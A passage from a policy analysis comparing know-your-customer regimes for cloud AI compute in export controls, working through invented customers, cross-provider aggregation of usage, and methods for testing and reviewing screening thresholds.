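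### Five customers under three regimes

Suppose five foreign customers, including a student, a reseller and a laboratory, rent chips in Japan from local branches of American cloud companies. The student rents for a weekend and the other four for a year. The chips are H100s unless stated otherwise. The laboratory uses four unconnected American companies, and none of the data centers has any other Chinese customers. The reseller is secretly supplying a Chinese AI developer, and the laboratory is training a large language model. The other three customers are what they appear to be.

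For the 2024 proposal, the table uses the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order. The tiered scheme is Egan and Heim's and uses a threshold of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Customer | 2024 proposed rule | November 2026 rule | Tiered scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A German university training a weather model on 2,000 chips | Identity check, because it is foreign. No training report, because the model has only one use. | No licence, because it has no parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. | Full identification, because it will use 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. No report, because nothing else suggests risk. |
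| The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese retailer, running recommendations on 1,000 chips | Identity check. No report, because it is not training a covered model. | Over the threshold with a Chinese parent, but exempt if it runs only recommendations and the reporting conditions are met. | Light check, because it will use 59 percent of the threshold amount. |
| A new Malaysian reseller with undisclosed customers and 5,000 chips | The lease can go ahead if the reseller has a written identification program. | The provider must find out who will use the 79 million TPP before going ahead. | Full identification, including the reseller's customers. No access if it refuses. |
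| A Chinese student in Shanghai renting eight chips | Identity check, because the student is foreign. | No licence, because the rule covers companies and eight chips are 1 percent of the threshold. | Light check. |
| A Chinese-owned laboratory using 300 B200s at each of four unconnected providers | Identity check at each provider. No report, because its use is below 10^26 FLOP. | No licence, because each provider supplies 10.8 million TPP. | Light check at each provider, because each sees 41 percent of the threshold amount. |

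The three regimes differ most in how they treat the reseller. Under the 2024 proposal, the reseller would keep its customers' names in its own files, so the American provider would never learn about the Chinese developer. The other two regimes would stop the lease until the reseller named its customers. If the reseller had instead been protecting the privacy of Malaysian hospitals, the 2024 proposal would have treated it correctly, while the other two would have delayed an honest business.

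Only the tiered scheme requires full identification from the university. This is a false alarm, but the burden is small compared with a lease that would cost about $56 million, and a German university can easily prove what it is.

The retailer comes closest to needing a licence under the November 2026 rule. It avoids one only if the provider can establish what the chips are doing, so a provider that didn't want the trouble could end an honest retailer's lease. The tiered scheme would not affect the retailer for a year. If it signed for two years, its total would be 19 percent over the threshold, and its Chinese parent would then trigger a report. A running total therefore penalises long-term customers even when their work is harmless and never changes. Egan and Heim's scheme is about training, so they could reasonably exclude recommendation work, but the provider would again have to confirm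 what the chips were being used for.

The 2024 proposal adds paperwork to the student's rental, which costs about $1,000. The check would be useful only if the student were a hacker. The student could repeat the training job from the *s1* paper about 55 times in a weekend without triggering any regime in the table.

All three miss the laboratory. In a year its 1,200 chips could perform 3.4 × 10^25 operations, enough for ten training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The 2024 proposal's threshold is so high that no report would be due even if one provider supplied all the chips. The other two thresholds are low enough, but nobody adds the four rentals together. Under the November 2026 rule, one of the providers might discover the problem by luck, because if BIS counts all of a data center's Chinese customers together, another such customer with just 34 B200s would put that site over the threshold.

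### Adding up use across providers

The providers could compare their customer lists, but competitors who exchange such information risk breaking American antitrust law. Egan and Heim note that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They want similar guidance for cloud rentals, or a law that protects providers who share customer information.

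They also suggest a technique called private set intersection. Each provider uses a secret key to turn its customers' names into codes. The providers then process each other's codes, so that a shared customer has the same code on both lists. They can then compare the lists to find the customers they share without learning anything about the rest.

Heim and Egan would use this to check whether a customer near the threshold at one provider was also using a lot of computing elsewhere. The invented laboratory would not set off such a check, because it never gets near the threshold at any provider. To catch it, the matching would have to start at a much lower level, perhaps a tenth of the threshold.

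Names are also poor evidence of a connection. If the laboratory rented through four front companies, one per provider, the providers would find no customer in common. They would need to compare ultimate parents and beneficial owners, but under the scheme they collect that information only from customers who reach the threshold. Egan and Heim expect each provider to detect when one entity poses as several of that provider's customers, but this doesn't help when the customers are spread across providers.

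A middle tier could fix this. Providers would ask for the customer's ultimate parent at a tenth of the threshold and collect passports and board lists later. The laboratory would have to name its parent to all four providers within three months. It could lie, but it would have to give all four the same false answer. The extra question would add little work, since a customer renting 300 B200s for a year has probably already negotiated a contract.

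The government could add up the providers' totals instead. Under Heim and Egan's proposal, providers would send regional totals every six months only to the Commerce Department, which reduces the antitrust risk because competitors wouldn't see them. Providers could report totals for their larger customers in the same way. BIS would learn more about those customers than under private matching, and Congress might have to resolve the conflict with the Stored Communications Act. But officials could check the names against the Entity List, company registries and intelligence that no provider has. For a few hundred large corporate customers, this looks more workable than asking rival companies to investigate together.

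Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen threshold would make splitting difficult in any case. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above today's largest training run, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten providers, and few companies can supply that much computing. This is a good argument about frontier models, but it doesn't apply to the laboratory, which needs only four modest rentals to train a model that would have been among the best two or three years ago.

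Technical monitoring is unlikely to replace shared records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, warns that software for recognising training becomes less accurate when a customer spreads the work over several providers. Kryś and colleagues, in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, suggest looking at how much data each group of chips exchanges and with which internet addresses, but they expect this to be hard unless providers share what they find. The computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could deliberately lengthen the gaps.

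Either method of adding works only for providers that take part. BIS could bring in foreign providers, such as Tencent, by making reporting a condition of chip licences.

### Finding out whether the criteria work

Heim and Egan recommend judging an indicator by both its sensitivity (the share of dangerous training runs it detects) and its specificity (the share of harmless activity it ignores). Regulators can count the customers a screen flags but not the dangerous ones it misses, so measuring sensitivity requires some customers already known to be high-risk.

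Officials could create test accounts by setting up companies with a hidden Chinese parent or an unexplained payer, placing orders just below the threshold at several providers, and recording which providers noticed. They could withdraw before the provider turned on the chips, since 1,000 chips cost about $77,000 a day. Even if providers caught all of 30 test accounts, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10 percent. The tests would also show only whether providers catch tricks that officials had thought of, so it would help to have outsiders design some of the tests.

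Auditing customers who passed the checks could find high-risk customers that the checks missed. In the earlier invented example, the screen cleared 455 of the 500 large accounts, and four of those were high risk. Auditing 100 of the 455 at random would give about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. Ten of the 99,500 small accounts were high risk, and auditing 1,000 small accounts at random would give only about a 10 percent chance. Random audits are therefore worth the money mainly in the upper tiers. The auditors would need payment records and access logs, because repeating the original check would miss the same customers.

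A regulator should also publish how often the criteria flag customers wrongly. Useful figures include how many customers each criterion flagged, how many of them the provider cleared, how many lost service, and how long customers waited. Accounts that a provider closed without investigating should be counted separately, or the provider could improve its record by turning people away. Heim and colleagues caution that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to the government. The same rate would be tolerable if each error led only to another question from the provider.

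The number of reports is a poor measure of success. Egan and Heim describe how American regulators failed to enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, reports rose sharply, and customers became more evasive. Banks filed more reports because they feared penalties, so the increase is weak evidence of how much crime the reports uncovered.

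Thresholds need fixed review dates because the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the threshold when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computing than earlier models needed. They would leave a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Egan and Heim propose a regular review by government and industry, which could also raise the threshold if society became better at coping with powerful models.

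The regulator must then be able to act on the review quickly. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's computing thresholds without new legislation. BIS can amend its own rules, but it isn't required to update a threshold that is out of date. If each threshold expired on a set date unless renewed, officials would at least have to look at the evidence.
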